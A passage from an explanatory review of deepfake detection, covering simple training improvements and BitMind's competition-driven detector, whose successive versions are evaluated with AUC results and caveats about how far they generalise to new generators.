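Later work has improved on ordinary training, but many of the gains come from simple changes. *SWAD* (Cha et al., 2021) averaged a network's weights over part of its training and beat the best earlier results on five collections by an average of 1.6 points. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) found that making the groups equal in size worked about as well as more elaborate methods. B-Free and Dual Data Alignment fit this pattern, since both use fairly standard training on better data. Fomin tried seven remedies for detectors of attacks on language models, and none came close to closing the gap.

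### Retraining as new generators appear

Even a detector that hasn't learned shortcuts will fall behind if new generators leave different traces. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) evaluate a detector that their employer, BitMind, makes and keeps updating.

BitMind draws on an open online competition. Some participants submit AI-generated images and videos, and earn more when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the reward. The company then develops the winning design further and trains it on recent material. To test whether the updates help, it ran successive versions on the same images and videos from recent generators:

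| Version | AUC, images | AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The test generators were new only to the November version. The later versions had trained on other output from the same generator families, so the table shows how much a detector improves after such training, not how well it detects output from unfamiliar generators. The detector's design may also have changed between versions. Miyachi and Uys have not yet retrained the same model without the most recent data, which would show how much that data contributed.

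They also tested the April version on material that participants submitted more than two months later. It flagged 92% of 16,068 generated images and 80% of 17,039 generated videos. None of these items could have been in its training data, but they came from the same competition that supplied much of that data, which may have included output from some of the same generators. The test included no real images or videos, so it could not measure false alarms.

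Deepfake-Eval-2024 provides a test from outside the competition. The April version reached an AUC of 0.915 on the benchmark's images and 0.822 on its videos, about the same as, or slightly better than, the best commercial detectors in the original study. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, it caught only 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. The comparison also favours the newer detector, which dates from more than a year after the original study and so had more recent material to train on. Results on fakes from 2024 also can't show how well it will detect fakes from 2027.

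On another collection, Miyachi and Uys's detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 image generators. Its weakest result was 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly instead of using an autoencoder. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector partly relies on autoencoder traces, which could cause future failures, although it did well on some other generators that have no autoencoder. The detector trained with Dual Data Alignment learned from autoencoder copies alone, yet it reached 94% balanced accuracy on images from ADM, which also works directly in pixels. Training this way therefore risks making a detector depend on autoencoder traces, but it doesn't always do so.
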